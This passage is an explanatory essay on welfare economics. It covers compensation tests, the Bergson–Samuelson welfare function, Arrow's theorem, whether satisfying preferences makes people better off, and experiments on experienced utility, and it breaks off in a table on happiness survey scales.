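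In 1950 the Oxford economist Ian Little gave a more extreme case, which The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics repeats. A change makes the richest man in England £1,000 million richer and takes £900 from each of the million poorest people. He gains £100 million more than they lose, so the change passes. Little proposed using Scitovsky's stricter test and also requiring that the change not make the distribution worse. He accepted that calling a distribution "worse" is a value judgement.

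### The Bergson–Samuelson social welfare function

Abram Bergson, in 1938, and Samuelson, in 1947, took a different approach. They thought economists should take an ethical judgement about distribution from outside economics and work out what it implies. They expressed the judgement as a function

W = W(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ),

where u₁ is the first person's utility and so on. W rises when anyone's utility rises and nobody's falls, so it is consistent with the Pareto criterion. An economist works out which combinations of utilities the available resources and technology allow, and picks the one with the highest W. It did not matter to Samuelson where the judgement came from. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, quotes him as allowing it to be the belief of "a benevolent despot, or a complete egotist", or even God.

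For instance, suppose one policy gives A nine loaves and B one, while another gives them four each, and each person's utility is the number of loaves they have. If W is the sum of their utilities, the first policy is better, by 10 to 8. If W is the product, the second is better, by 16 to 9.

The utilities can be merely ordinal. If we used the square of B's loaves as B's utility, we could rewrite W to take the square root first, and the policies would rank as before. W therefore doesn't measure anyone's feelings. Someone has decided how A's bread should count against B's, which is what Robbins had asked economists to admit in 1938.

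The difficulty is choosing a social welfare function, W. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics describes a dilemma that Jan de Graaff raised in 1957. An economist who assumes too little about W will only rediscover the conditions for Pareto optimality, while one who assumes too much will rediscover his own preferences. Graaff thought that people might agree on how much equality they want, but not on other questions, such as how much weight to give the future.

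### What Arrow proved

Letting people vote on policies does not always produce a ranking. Suppose three people vote on how to divide £100 between them. Division x gives them £50, £20 and £30 respectively, y gives them £30, £50 and £20, and z gives them £20, £30 and £50. If everyone votes for the division that gives them the larger share, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each time by two votes to one. Every division loses to another, so we cannot use the votes to decide which is best.

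Arrow asked whether any other method could avoid this problem. He published his answer in the 1950 article and in the book *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). He considered rules that take everyone's ranking of the options and produce a social ranking, which must cover every pair of options and contain no cycles. He then required such a rule to meet five conditions:

1. It works for a wide range of individual rankings, including every possible ranking of at least three options.
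2. If society prefers x to y, and x then rises in some people's rankings while nothing else changes, society still prefers x to y.
3. The social ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
4. The rule does not fix the social ranking of any pair of options in advance, whatever people want.
5. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences the social ranking always follows.

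Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions. Later writers often replace the second and fourth with the Pareto principle, that society prefers x to y if everyone does. Arrow derived this principle from his own conditions.

His proof for two people uses Ann and Ben, who must rank a park, a school and a bridge. Suppose the social ranking follows Ann whenever she prefers the park to the school and Ben prefers the school. Suppose also that Ann's order is park, school, bridge and Ben's is school, bridge, park. The social ranking then puts the park above the school, because it follows Ann, and the school above the bridge, because both prefer the school. It must therefore put the park above the bridge. Only Ann has that preference, so by independence the social ranking follows her whenever she prefers the park to the bridge and Ben prefers the bridge.

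Arrow repeated this step with other rankings until Ann got her way against Ben on every pair, in both directions. By the second condition, she also gets her way when Ben is indifferent, so she is a dictator. The same reasoning applies to Ben, so to avoid a dictator, the rule must treat two options as equally good whenever Ann and Ben disagree about them.

But this leads to a contradiction. Let Ann again rank the options park, school, bridge, and let Ben rank them bridge, park, school. Both prefer the park to the school, so the park must rank above the school. They disagree about the school and the bridge, so those two must tie, which puts the park above the bridge. But they also disagree about the park and the bridge, so those two should tie.

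### Arrow and Samuelson

Arrow claimed in 1950 that his theorem also shows that nobody can construct a Bergson–Samuelson function. Samuelson objected that a society has only one set of preferences at a time, and his function needs to rank policies only for that set. Arrow's second and third conditions compare what a rule does for different sets, so they do not apply to his function. This seems a good defence of an economist working out what one ethical belief implies for a particular society, but it does not help someone looking for a general method that still works if people change their minds.

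In 1976 Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng in one paper, and Robert Parks in another, proved similar theorems for a single set of preferences. They assumed neutrality, which requires a rule to treat all pairs of options alike. If everyone ranks w and z the same way they rank x and y, society must do so too. Pearce recounts that Samuelson answered with an example about dividing 100 chocolates between two people. Suppose B has all 100 and we want B to give one to A. A prefers this and B does not. If A instead had 99 and B had one, they would have the same preferences about B giving A that last chocolate, so neutrality would require us to approve of that as well.

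Arrow and Samuelson both later softened their positions. By 1983 Arrow described the rumour that his theorem had made Bergson's function self-contradictory as "quite confused". In 1987 Samuelson conceded that he and Bergson sometimes deliberately violated independence. By then, many economists had lost interest in the subject. Kawamata writes in *The Rise and Fall of Ordinalism in the History of 20th Century* that theorists who failed to solve Arrow's problem eventually realised that the programme of welfare economics built on ordinal utility "was not operational".

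### Whether Arrow's conditions throw away too much

Arrow restated his theorem as a result about what follows "if we exclude the possibility of interpersonal comparisons of utility". A rule that uses only rankings has no direct information about how much anyone gains or loses. Pearce imagines having to choose for five kindergarten children. Four prefer option x and one prefers y, so x looks better. He then learns that under x the four children can choose from 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while the fifth will die of a disease that y would cure. No child's ranking has changed, yet he now thinks y is clearly better. With only two options the independence condition has no effect, so the problem comes entirely from using only rankings.

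Independence also rules out indirect evidence about how much people care. Arrow illustrated the condition with a voting method used in clubs. Three voters rank four candidates, who get four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a fourth. Two voters rank them x, y, z, w, and the other ranks them z, w, x, y. Candidate x wins with 10 points, against 8 for z. If y drops out and the voters rank the remaining three, x and z tie, although nobody has changed their mind about either and everyone thought y worse than x. Arrow thought this unreasonable, and argued that if a candidate dies we should delete the name from everyone's list.

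The method gives this result because it treats the number of candidates a voter ranks between x and z as a measure of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. Pearce thinks this evidence is worth having. If Ann ranks the school and the bridge next to each other, and Ben ranks twenty options between them, we have some reason to think the choice matters more to Ben. Sen had been more cautious, because a voter may rank many options between two that they value almost equally, and none between two that they value very differently.

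Pearce supports his view by imagining a sympathetic observer who knows everyone's rankings but is uncertain how they would experience each option. She has consistent preferences of her own, respects unanimous preferences and treats everyone alike. Her choices meet all of Arrow's conditions except independence, which his theorem implies they must violate. Pearce concludes that the theorem is a warning against throwing away information rather than a paradox.

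The argument shows that a reasonable person need not accept independence. But the rankings alone do not determine how the observer should use the extra information. She must already have a way of settling conflicts between people in each situation she thinks possible, and another sympathetic observer could settle them differently. Hicks would probably have said that she was measuring welfare by her own standard.

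Pearce blames Arrow's choice of conditions on logical positivism, the philosophical movement that counted statements as meaningful only if observation could verify them. Arrow's decision to use only rankings is good evidence for this, since he assumed that utility is not measurable "in any sense relevant to welfare economics". Positivism explains the independence condition less convincingly, because Arrow also gave moral reasons for it. In one of his examples, people who like wine receive more wine and less bread than people who abstain, and everyone thinks this fair. All the wine is then destroyed. Arrow thought the wine-lovers' taste for something they can no longer have does not entitle them to extra bread. Someone who believes we can measure how much the wine-lovers miss the wine could still agree with him.

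### What comparisons make possible again

Arrow kept his ban on comparing people and suggested that their values might be similar enough to avoid the problem. Amartya Sen, in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), asked what happens if a rule can use more information than rankings. He classified information by which changes to the utility numbers leave their meaning intact.

Arrow's theorem still applies if each person has a separate cardinal utility scale. Suppose Ann's utilities from two policies are 10 and 14. By changing the zero and the unit of her scale, we can turn them into 0 and 1, 3 and 300, or any other two numbers in the same order. We can do the same to Ben's numbers independently. If the rule may use only people's utilities from the two policies it is ranking, and must give the same answer after every such change, it can use only each person's order of the two policies,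 so Arrow's theorem applies. The cardinal utilities that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from lotteries therefore avoid the impossibility only if we can also compare them between people.

Comparing people's welfare makes several rules possible. If we can tell who is better off, even if not by how much, we can choose the policy under which the worst-off person does best, and break ties by comparing the next worst-off. If we can compare the sizes of gains and losses, we can choose the policy with the highest total utility, as in the equally weighted version of Harsanyi's sum. Both rules rank all policies without cycles, respect unanimous preferences and have no dictator. They also satisfy a version of independence, because they rank any two policies using only people's utilities under those two.

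These rules can disagree. Suppose a policy raises Ann's utility from 10 to 14 and lowers Ben's from 50 to 40, on a scale that applies to both. The policy helps Ann, the worse off of the two, but reduces the total from 60 to 54. Choosing between the rules requires a moral judgement about whether helping the worst-off matters more than increasing the total.

Sen also showed that comparisons between people can be useful even when they are only partly precise. In the £100 transfer discussed earlier, rough limits on how strongly B feels things can be enough to determine whether the total rises.

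## Whether getting what you prefer makes you better off

Pareto's criterion and the compensation test both count it as a gain when a person gets something they rank higher. But people sometimes want things that do them no good. To move from what people choose to what is good for them, an economist needs an argument like this:

1. People choose what they prefer.
2. People prefer what is better for them.
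3. So what people choose is better for them.

Nothing economists established in the 1930s supports the claim that getting what you prefer makes you better off. Hicks and Allen's theory of demand and Samuelson's weak axiom could both hold for a man who smokes forty cigarettes a day, buys fewer when the price rises, and is dying of lung disease. Robbins's argument is about comparing two people, so we can't learn from it what is good for either of them.

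The argument also needs "prefer" to mean the same thing in both premises. Suppose a mother spends her savings on her son's training instead of on an operation that would stop the pain in her knee. If "prefers" means only "chooses", then she chooses what she prefers, but it doesn't follow that the training is better for her. If it means "judges better for herself", then people who judge well prefer what is better for them, but she has not chosen what she prefers. Hausman's definition, on which a preference takes into account everything a person cares about, doesn't help either, because she cares about her son as well as herself.

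### From "higher on a ranking" to "better off"

In 1939 Hicks described an improvement in someone's position as "an upward movement on his scale of preferences", but within a few lines he was calling people who make such movements "better off". He wrote that if nobody else loses, economic welfare has increased "from any point of view". He immediately corrected himself, writing that what really increases is the "efficiency of the system as a means of satisfying wants".

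He was right to correct himself. Suppose a cheaper way of making heroin halves its price and affects nobody but the addicts. They can now buy more of what they want most, so this is a Pareto improvement, and the economy has become more efficient at satisfying wants. But someone who thinks that welfare is health, or pleasant experiences over a lifetime, would deny that the addicts' welfare has increased. Hicks compared economists to archaeologists, who can judge how well a flint tool works because people made it for a purpose. They can find that one arrowhead kills better than another without deciding whether the killing benefited anyone.

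The change in the meaning of "satisfaction" is easy to miss because the word stayed the same. Pigou used it for a state of mind. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) explains that a preference counts as satisfied if the thing preferred happens.

Fumagalli also mentions economists who use "welfare" as a technical term for a person's preference ranking and claim no connection with how well that person's life goes. By that definition, getting something they rank higher always increases a person's welfare. But a minister who hears that a policy raises welfare will probably take this as a reason to adopt it, and the definition alone doesn't provide one.

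### Who held the view

According to Davis, the ordinalists equated being better off with getting what one prefers. Hicks's 1939 wording partly fits this description, but Robbins's position does not. Robbins wanted to keep value judgements out of economics, and a person can do that while holding any view about what makes a life go well.

Samuelson's social welfare function could represent any ethical belief, so an economist who used it did not have to respect people's own rankings. According to Backhouse and colleagues, Samuelson accepted people's judgements of their own welfare when he confined himself to values he thought were generally accepted. He thought economists needed more than those values to reach conclusions about policy, because they also had to consider how income is distributed. He also cared about the process that leads to an outcome.

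Samuelson recalled that Robbins's criticism had hit economists hard. Most had entered the subject "seeking the good", and they learned in midlife that "theirs was only the craft of a plumber, dentist, or cost accountant" (quoted in Suzumura 2016, *Pigou’s “Old” Welfare Economics, Hicks’s Farewell to Welfarism, and Sen’s Non-Consequentialist Economics*). This may help to explain why economists kept the word "welfare" when their theory gave them only rankings.

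Hicks eventually renounced the approach he had helped to found, which he named "Economic Welfarism". He did so in the preface to his *Essays in World Economics* (1959), which he called a "Manifesto". He wrote that his disagreement was about "the transition from Utility to the more general good, Welfare", rather than about whether utilities can be measured or compared.

Hicks's main example was monopoly. Economists had worked out in detail how far a monopoly takes an economy from the optimum that perfect competition would reach, yet the people who write laws against monopoly found little help in economics textbooks. Hicks thought the textbooks had left out the main issues, which were security, freedom and equity. Suppose a merger lowers prices for everyone in a town but leaves workers there with only one possible employer. Even if the lower prices make up for the workers' losses, the workers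 have less freedom than before, and Hicks now thought economists should take this into account.

A person can reject welfarism without rejecting the preference-satisfaction view. They might think that people's lives go better only when they get what they prefer, but that governments should sometimes protect freedom at the expense of people's preferences. Backhouse and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "welfarism". The first is that social welfare depends only on how well individuals fare, however we measure that. The second adds that individual welfare must be measured by ordinal utility. Hicks's monopoly example is an objection to the first claim, so it does not show what he thought makes an individual's life go well.

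Hicks wrote that "the liberal goods are goods", but he thought we must weigh them against other values rather than always put liberty first. Suzumura doubts that this weighing can work in general, because of a theorem Sen published in 1970. Sen's example is about a prudish man, a lewd man and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

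If each man decides about his own reading, the prude will not read the book and the lewd man will. But both men would prefer the prude to read it rather than the lewd man, so respecting their freedom leads to an outcome that is not Pareto optimal. Sen proved that no rule can guarantee both freedom of this kind and respect for unanimous preferences, whatever people's preferences are. Hicks proposed only to weigh the two against each other, which allows for cases where one has to give way, so Sen's proof is not a serious objection to his proposal.

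Backhouse and colleagues argue that leading economists often departed from welfarism when they dealt with practical problems. Arrow, for example, came to think that we should reject Pareto judgements when they conflict with certain legal rights, as with child trafficking. Other economists objected to the idea that polluters and their victims could bargain their way to an efficient outcome, because they thought it immoral to ask victims to bribe polluters.

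Most of these examples are about rights and distribution, so they show that economists cared about more than individual welfare, but not what they thought individual welfare was. Two other examples are more relevant. Pigou wrote about needs that people might not recognise in themselves, and the economist Richard Musgrave, who wrote a standard text on public finance, defended public provision of "merit goods", which a community thinks people should have even if they would not buy them. But Pigou was not an ordinalist, so we have better evidence that ordinalists rejected preferences as the only standard for policy than that they rejected them as the standard of a person's own good.

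### Making a life better or showing that it is better

There are two ways to connect preferences with welfare. On the constitutive reading, getting what we prefer itself makes our lives go better. On the evidential reading, our preferences are a sign of what is good for us, but something else makes it good. These readings correspond to Broome's two ways of getting from a ranking to a person's good.

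In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson defend the evidential reading. They reject the constitutive reading because people's preferences are not always about their own interests, and because people with false beliefs can prefer what is worse for them. They argue that welfare economists do not need it, since preferences reliably indicate what is good for people who are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them.

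These conditions hold better for some choices than for others. Suppose people pick the better of two breakfasts nine times out of ten, but the better of two pension plans only five times out of ten. Their preference between the breakfasts is then good evidence of which is better for them, but their preference between the pension plans is no better evidence than a coin toss. Someone who accepts the constitutive reading cannot treat preferences as evidence that sometimes fails in this way, unless they say that some preferences don't count.

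Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that this strategy does not yet fully solve the problem, partly because we still need a way to find out when preferences are reliable. Hausman and McPherson claim that welfare economics does not depend on any philosophical theory of well-being, but to test whether people choose good pension plans, we have to compare their choices with something else. If we check whether they can afford to heat their homes in old age, we are assuming that warmth is good for them. That is fairly safe because almost every theory of welfare implies it. It would be harder to test whether people make good choices about religion or marriage.

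### Cases where preference and welfare come apart

A thirsty walker drinks from a stream because he thinks the water is clean. It is polluted, and he is ill for a week. He got what he chose, but it made him worse off.

Someone who thinks that welfare consists in getting what we prefer has two replies. The first, for which Fumagalli cites the philosopher Chris Heathwood, is that satisfying an ill-informed preference can frustrate other preferences that matter more to the person. The walker also prefers not to be ill, so overall he gets less of what he prefers. The second is that he wanted clean water and did not get it, just as Romeo wanted to escape a life without Juliet and was wrong about his options. Both replies are reasonable, but they prevent us from inferring the walker's welfare from his choice, and an economist who only saw him drink would have counted it as a gain.

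The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a different kind of case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose you meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and you strongly want him to recover. You never see him again and forget about him. Years later he recovers, but you never hear of it. You got what you wanted, but it is hard to believe that your life has gone any better. You had no false beliefs, so giving you more information would not remove the problem.

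Preferences like this can affect policy. Suppose a million people would each pay £5 to protect a whale population they will never see. An official who adds up these amounts will count £5 million of benefits to those people. The whales may well be worth protecting, but it is doubtful that protecting them makes the people's own lives better by that much, especially if most of the people never find out whether it worked.

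We could count only preferences about a person's own life. This excludes the case of the stranger, but it is hard to say what else it excludes. A father may care more about whether his estranged daughter is happy than about anything that happens to him, and it is unclear whether this preference is about his own life. We could instead count a preference only if the person knows it has been satisfied. But then welfare depends partly on what people experience or believe, which is a step towards the mental-state view.

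Fumagalli replies that many cases are not contested, since people often know whether they have got what they prefer and often prefer things that concern their own lives. He argues that contested cases are difficult because questions about welfare are complicated, and that other theories have contested cases too. This is a good reason not to reject preferences as a guide to welfare, but it gives less support to the constitutive reading. Someone who thinks preferences are only evidence of welfare would also expect the two to agree in ordinary cases, and could easily explain the case of the stranger, because your preference was never about your own interests.

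The last case is about people who have come to want little because they have little. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Suppose a ten-year-old girl wants to stay at school, but her village educates only boys. By the time she is twenty, she prefers keeping house to studying and would turn down a place at a college. Her life is now at the top of her current ranking but near the bottom of the one she had at ten. Economists who use only rankings have no basis for choosing between the two. The economists Pigou described in 1951 avoided the question by comparing situations only when people's desires stay the same.

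The woman may know exactly what a college could teach her, so correcting her beliefs might not change her mind. On the evidential reading, her preference is still weak evidence of what is good for her. Studying was never possible, so she would probably have come to prefer keeping house whether or not studying was better for her. But some preferences that people adapt to their circumstances aren't misleading. A pianist who loses a hand may come to love teaching more than she ever loved performing, and we may think she has found something just as good. To explain why we trust her new preference more than the other woman's, we probably need some idea of what is good for people that doesn't come from their preferences.

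### Informed preferences

One way to fix the preference-satisfaction view is to count only the preferences people would have if they knew more. Fumagalli distinguishes three versions of the view. The actual version counts whatever people prefer now. The ideal version counts what they would prefer with complete information and unlimited ability to think. Fumagalli defends an informed version between these two, which counts the preferences people can form using accurate information and careful judgement. It allows some ignorance and inconsistency.

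A problem with the ideal version is that a person who knew everything might not want things the real person needs. An Ann who knew every word in English would have no use for a dictionary, but the real Ann might need one. Some philosophers therefore ask what the fully informed Ann would want the real Ann to have, which would presumably include the dictionary. Critics object that someone with complete knowledge would be so unlike Ann that it is unclear why her wishes should settle what is good for Ann. Sarch also points out that if complete information includes knowing the true theory of welfare, the view amounts only to the claim that Ann would prefer what is good for her if she knew what that was.

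The informed version is easy to apply to the walker, because we can tell him about the pollution and see whether he still drinks. It is harder to apply when one person's choices conflict and none of their beliefs are false. Suppose every January Ben decides to save £200 a month, and every payday he spends it. He knows what his pension will be and knows his own habits. Giving him more facts can't show us which of his two preferences is the informed one.

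Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to economists who try to recover a person's true preferences by removing the effects of error. According to Fumagalli, they think this assumes that everyone has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and they see no general reason to think such agents exist. Fumagalli replies that we only need to check whether a preference is well informed and consistent, whatever mental process produced it. He also cites experiments in which people who had made circular choices were willing to change them once they noticed.

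This is a good answer when people agree that they have made a mistake. But if Ben says on payday that he was wrong to spend the money, and says in January that he was too strict with himself, an economist still has to decide which judgement to accept. Fumagalli accepts that economists sometimes make value judgements when they reconstruct preferences, and argues that they can often narrow the answer to a range. For Ben, that range might run from £0 to £200 a month, which would be little help to a government deciding how much to encourage him to save.

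### Excluding antisocial preferences

Harsanyi wanted to count only the preferences people would have if they knew all the relevant facts and were in the best state of mind for choosing rationally. He also wanted to exclude antisocial preferences, such as those based on "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". Philosophers sometimes call this laundering preferences.

Harsanyi added up people's utilities, so excluding antisocial preferences can change his conclusions. Suppose ten people each gain 1 unit of utility from watching a bully humiliate a man, who loses 8. The total rises by 2 if we count everyone's preferences, but falls by 8 if we exclude the spectators' sadism. Excluding envy can also change what counts as a Pareto improvement. If Ben envies Ann, giving her a new car is a Pareto improvement only if we ignore his envy.

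Fumagalli notes the objection that what is good for a person is a different question from what is morally good. If the spectators enjoy the humiliation and do not regret it, it may well be good for them, even though providing it is wrong. We could count it as part of their welfare but ignore it when choosing policies. We would then be judging policies by something other than individual welfare, as Hicks proposed in his Manifesto.

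Someone also has to decide which preferences to exclude. In Sen's example, if we ignore what each man wants the other to read, the conflict disappears, because the prude would rather not read the book and the lewd man would rather read it. But the prude probably thinks his objection to the book is moral rather than malicious. Economists who exclude it make a moral judgement that he would reject, and using people's own preferences was attractive partly because it seemed to make such judgements unnecessary.

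### Using only choices that agree

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel (2009) tried to judge welfare from choices without assuming that people have a single consistent set of preferences. As Fumagalli describes their approach, one option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If the choice between two options depends on some feature of the situation that seems irrelevant to welfare, economists should leave them unranked.

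For example, Clara chooses fruit or cake, whichever the canteen puts at the front, but she never chooses cold porridge when she could have either. Fruit and cake are both better for her than porridge, but neither is better than the other. We can treat prices the same way. If she will pay up to £3 for a mug presented one way and up to £6 for the same mug presented another way, then buying it for £2 makes her better off and buying it for £7 makes her worse off. At £4, we cannot tell from her choices whether buying it makes her better or worse off.

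This approach does not require economists to pick one of Clara's choices as the true one, but it leaves many questions unanswered. Fumagalli quotes Bernheim as admitting that the approach "may not be very discerning" when people's choices are often inconsistent. Economists also have to decide which features of a situation are irrelevant to welfare. Where the canteen puts the fruit seems irrelevant, but whether an apple is the last one in the bowl does not, and economists cannot learn the difference from choices alone.

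Bernheim also allows economists to ignore choices that are demonstrably mistaken. He counts a choice as a mistake if the person's understanding of the options conflicted with the information available to them, and they would have chosen differently if it hadn't. This covers a walker who misread a sign about pollution. Taken literally, it doesn't cover a walker who had no way of knowing about the pollution, although the water is just as bad for him. It also doesn't cover the woman who always chooses to keep house, because her choices are consistent and she understands them, so on this approach keeping house is unambiguously better for her.

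### Why economists still use preferences

One good reason to use people's preferences in policy, even if people are sometimes wrong about what is good for them, is respect for their right to decide. Doctors usually accept an adult's refusal of a blood transfusion on religious grounds, although many of them think refusing is bad for the patient, because they think the decision is the patient's. This reason does not depend on whether people are good judges of their own welfare, so it does not support the claim that they are better off when they get what they prefer.

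Another reason to let people choose for themselves is that officials may choose worse. Backhouse and colleagues note that critics of alternatives to welfarism worry about paternalism, because outside experts would decide which facts about people's lives matter. Suppose people choose the better of two options 70 per cent of the time, and an official choosing for them would do so 60 per cent of the time. People would make many mistakes, but fewer than if the official decided. Officials may also have their own interests, and they often know little about the lives of the people they decide for.

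This argument depends on the facts about each kind of choice. Shoppers know far more than any official about which bread they like. But they can't test a medicine for themselves, and a regulator who has seen the clinical trial results is probably a better judge of whether it works. Someone who accepts the evidential reading can therefore support free choice of bread and regulation of medicines for the same reason.

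Economists also use preferences because they can get data on them. Pigou had similarly limited his subject to welfare that can be measured in money, because he thought that "analytical machinery can get a firm grip" only on something measurable. Shops record millions of purchases, but nobody records how well each buyer's life is going. Purchases are not necessarily accurate evidence of welfare just because they are recorded. They are likely to be better evidence when people buy the same thing often and soon find out whether they like it. A person who buys a bad loaf can try another baker the next day, but most people choose a pension only a few times and may not find out for thirty years that they chose badly.

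## Whether experience can be measured after all

Economists who relied on choices may have thought feelings were irrelevant to welfare, or only that nobody could measure them. Purchases are easier to record than feelings, so either view could lead them to study choices. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) gives two standard reasons for leaving feelings out. The first is that nobody can observe or measure them. The second is that choices already contain the information, because a rational person who wants pleasant experiences will choose the options that provide them.

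Neither reason implies that experience is irrelevant to welfare. Fisher and Hicks also found that they could explain demand without feelings, but that finding is about prices. Robbins accepted people's reports of their own minds and objected only to comparing one mind with another. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, economists after Robbins "effectively gave up on measuring or comparing people's feelings". If they gave up for the two standard reasons, evidence could show that they were wrong to do so.

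### Experienced utility and decision utility

Kahneman and colleagues distinguish experienced utility, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an outcome feels, from decision utility, which is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices. In their example, a man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, and the one on the left gives him an electric shock. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he doesn't mind which toaster he uses. The two toasters have the same decision utility for him but very different experienced utilities.

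Most outcomes last for some time, so Kahneman and colleagues also distinguish how a moment feels (instant utility) from how a person later rates the whole episode (remembered utility). Total utility is the value of the episode calculated from the instant utility of its moments. Jevons and Edgeworth had calculated it as the area under a curve of pleasure over time, which requires a quantity of pleasure at every moment. Kahneman and colleagues prove that a ranking of moments is enough if we also know which moments are neutral and can rank whole episodes in a way that meets certain conditions.

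Suppose we judge ten minutes of pain at level 8 to be as bad as thirty minutes at level 4. A minute at level 8 must then count three times as much as a minute at level 4, even though 8 is only twice 4. Durations play the role here that probabilities played in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, and they give a scale on which only the unit is arbitrary.

The most important condition is that the value of one stretch of time does not depend on what comes before or after it. A week that starts badly and ends well is therefore as good as a week with the same feelings in the reverse order. Kahneman and colleagues point out that a hard morning may change how a walk feels in the afternoon, but they count this as a change in the afternoon's feelings. Someone who thinks an improving life is better than a declining one, even if the moments feel the same, will reject the condition, and measuring the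 moments more accurately would not settle the disagreement.

Kahneman and colleagues argue that feelings are measurable because they are like loudness and warmth, which are just as subjective and which psychologists have measured for decades. The pleasure of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks increase regularly with the stimulus, in a similar pattern from person to person. This is good evidence that people's reports follow their feelings, but it does not answer Jevons's objection. If B felt everything a thousand times as strongly as A, B's pain could still rise with the voltage in the same pattern, and he could give the same numbers.

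The neutral point helps more with comparing people. If we put one hand in warm water and the other in slightly warmer water, after a while neither hand feels hot or cold. Kahneman and colleagues think this neutral feeling is the same whatever produces it, and that pleasure and pain have a similar zero. If they are right, we could say that a person in pain is worse off at that moment than a person who feels neutral, without knowing how strongly either of them feels things.

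### Choosing by memory

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) tested the second standard reason, that choices reveal experience. The experimenters recruited 32 male students at the University of California. In the short trial, each student held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to about 15°C, which was still unpleasant. Half the students had the short trial first. After both trials, the experimenters asked each student which one he wanted to repeat.

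Twenty-two of the 32 students chose to repeat the long trial. They had recorded their discomfort on a scale from 0 to 14 during the trials. Among the 21 whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end of the long trial, 17 chose to repeat it, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a second experiment without the running record, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

An ordinalist cannot dismiss this result by relabelling the discomfort scale. The long trial contained all the pain of the short one, plus 30 more painful seconds at the end. Those seconds still count as painful however we stretch or squeeze the numbers, so the students chose the option with more pain.

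They seem to have chosen the trial they remembered as less unpleasant. Most students said the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. One compared the lengths after choosing and muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." In this and related experiments, people's ratings of an episode were close to the average of its worst moment and its end, and its length made little difference. The 21 students' average discomfort was 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If 8.5 was also the worst moment, this rule gives the short trial 8.5 and the long trial about 6.5.

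Kahneman and colleagues report that people who compare the two patterns of pain on paper almost always choose the shorter one, and nothing the students said suggested that they thought a better memory was worth an extra 30 seconds of pain. Someone who holds the informed version of the preference-satisfaction view can therefore agree that the students made a mistake. But the experiment is still a problem for economists who infer what is good for people from their actual choices.

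Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, tried the same idea on 682 hospital patients. A colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible tube, was often painful, and many patients did not come back for another. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. These patients felt less pain in the final minutes than the others (1.7 against 2.5 on a ten-point scale) and afterwards rated the whole procedure less unpleasant (4.4 against 4.9).

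The trial is good evidence that a gentler ending improves the memory, but weaker evidence that it affects choices. Over about five years, 53 per cent of the patients with the longer ending came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48 per cent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for the patients' histories, their reasons for having the procedure and what the doctors found. The trial also does not show people preferring more pain to less. Average pain and length were about the same in both groups, and multiplying them gives a pain total of roughly 97 for the longer ending and 99 for the usual one.

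Unlike the students, the patients also had reasons to want a better memory. Remembering is itself an experience, and a patient who comes back may live longer because doctors find a cancer early. The longer ending adds discomfort in the hospital, but it may be good for the patient if we count the years afterwards. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* examines whether it is ethical for doctors to extend a procedure for this purpose.

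### Choosing against one's own predictions

In the cold-water experiment, people misjudged what they had felt. People may also choose an option while believing that another would make them happier. *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) reports the answers of 2,699 people to questions about imaginary decisions. The respondents were patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of American adults, and students at Cornell University. One decision was between a job paying $80,000 a year that allows seven and a half hours of sleep and one paying $140,000 that allows only six. Most respondents said which job they would choose and which would give them a happier life, while others answered only one of these questions.

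On average, people's choices matched their predictions 83 per cent of the time. The mismatches were mostly in one direction. Among the Denver patients, 12 per cent expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1 per cent did the reverse. Among the Cornell students, the figures were 23 per cent and 1 per cent. When Benjamin and colleagues offered the students an apple or an orange, only 5 per cent of their choices conflicted with their predictions.

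Students' choices matched their expected happiness less often in decisions they considered important. When they had to choose between following their interests and a more practical career, 35 per cent of those who expected a difference in happiness chose the career although they thought following their interests would make them happier. An economist who inferred expected happiness from choices would be wrong about these students. Sense of purpose, control over life, family happiness and social status helped explain people's choices.

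These were imaginary choices and predictions, so we don't know what the students would have done or felt in real life. We also can't tell whether someone who takes the better-paid job is making a mistake or wants something besides happiness. In either case, the second standard reason fails, because it assumes that people try to have the best experiences and are good at it.

### Relabelling happiness

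Economists who study happiness usually rely on surveys, which often ask people to call themselves "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, object that these answers are only ranked categories. Researchers usually number them 1, 2 and 3 and take averages, which assumes that the two steps between categories are equal, but the answers do not show that they are.

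Suppose we survey ten people in each of two towns.

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average using 1, 2, 3 | Average using 1, 2, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town A | 1 | 7 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Town B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

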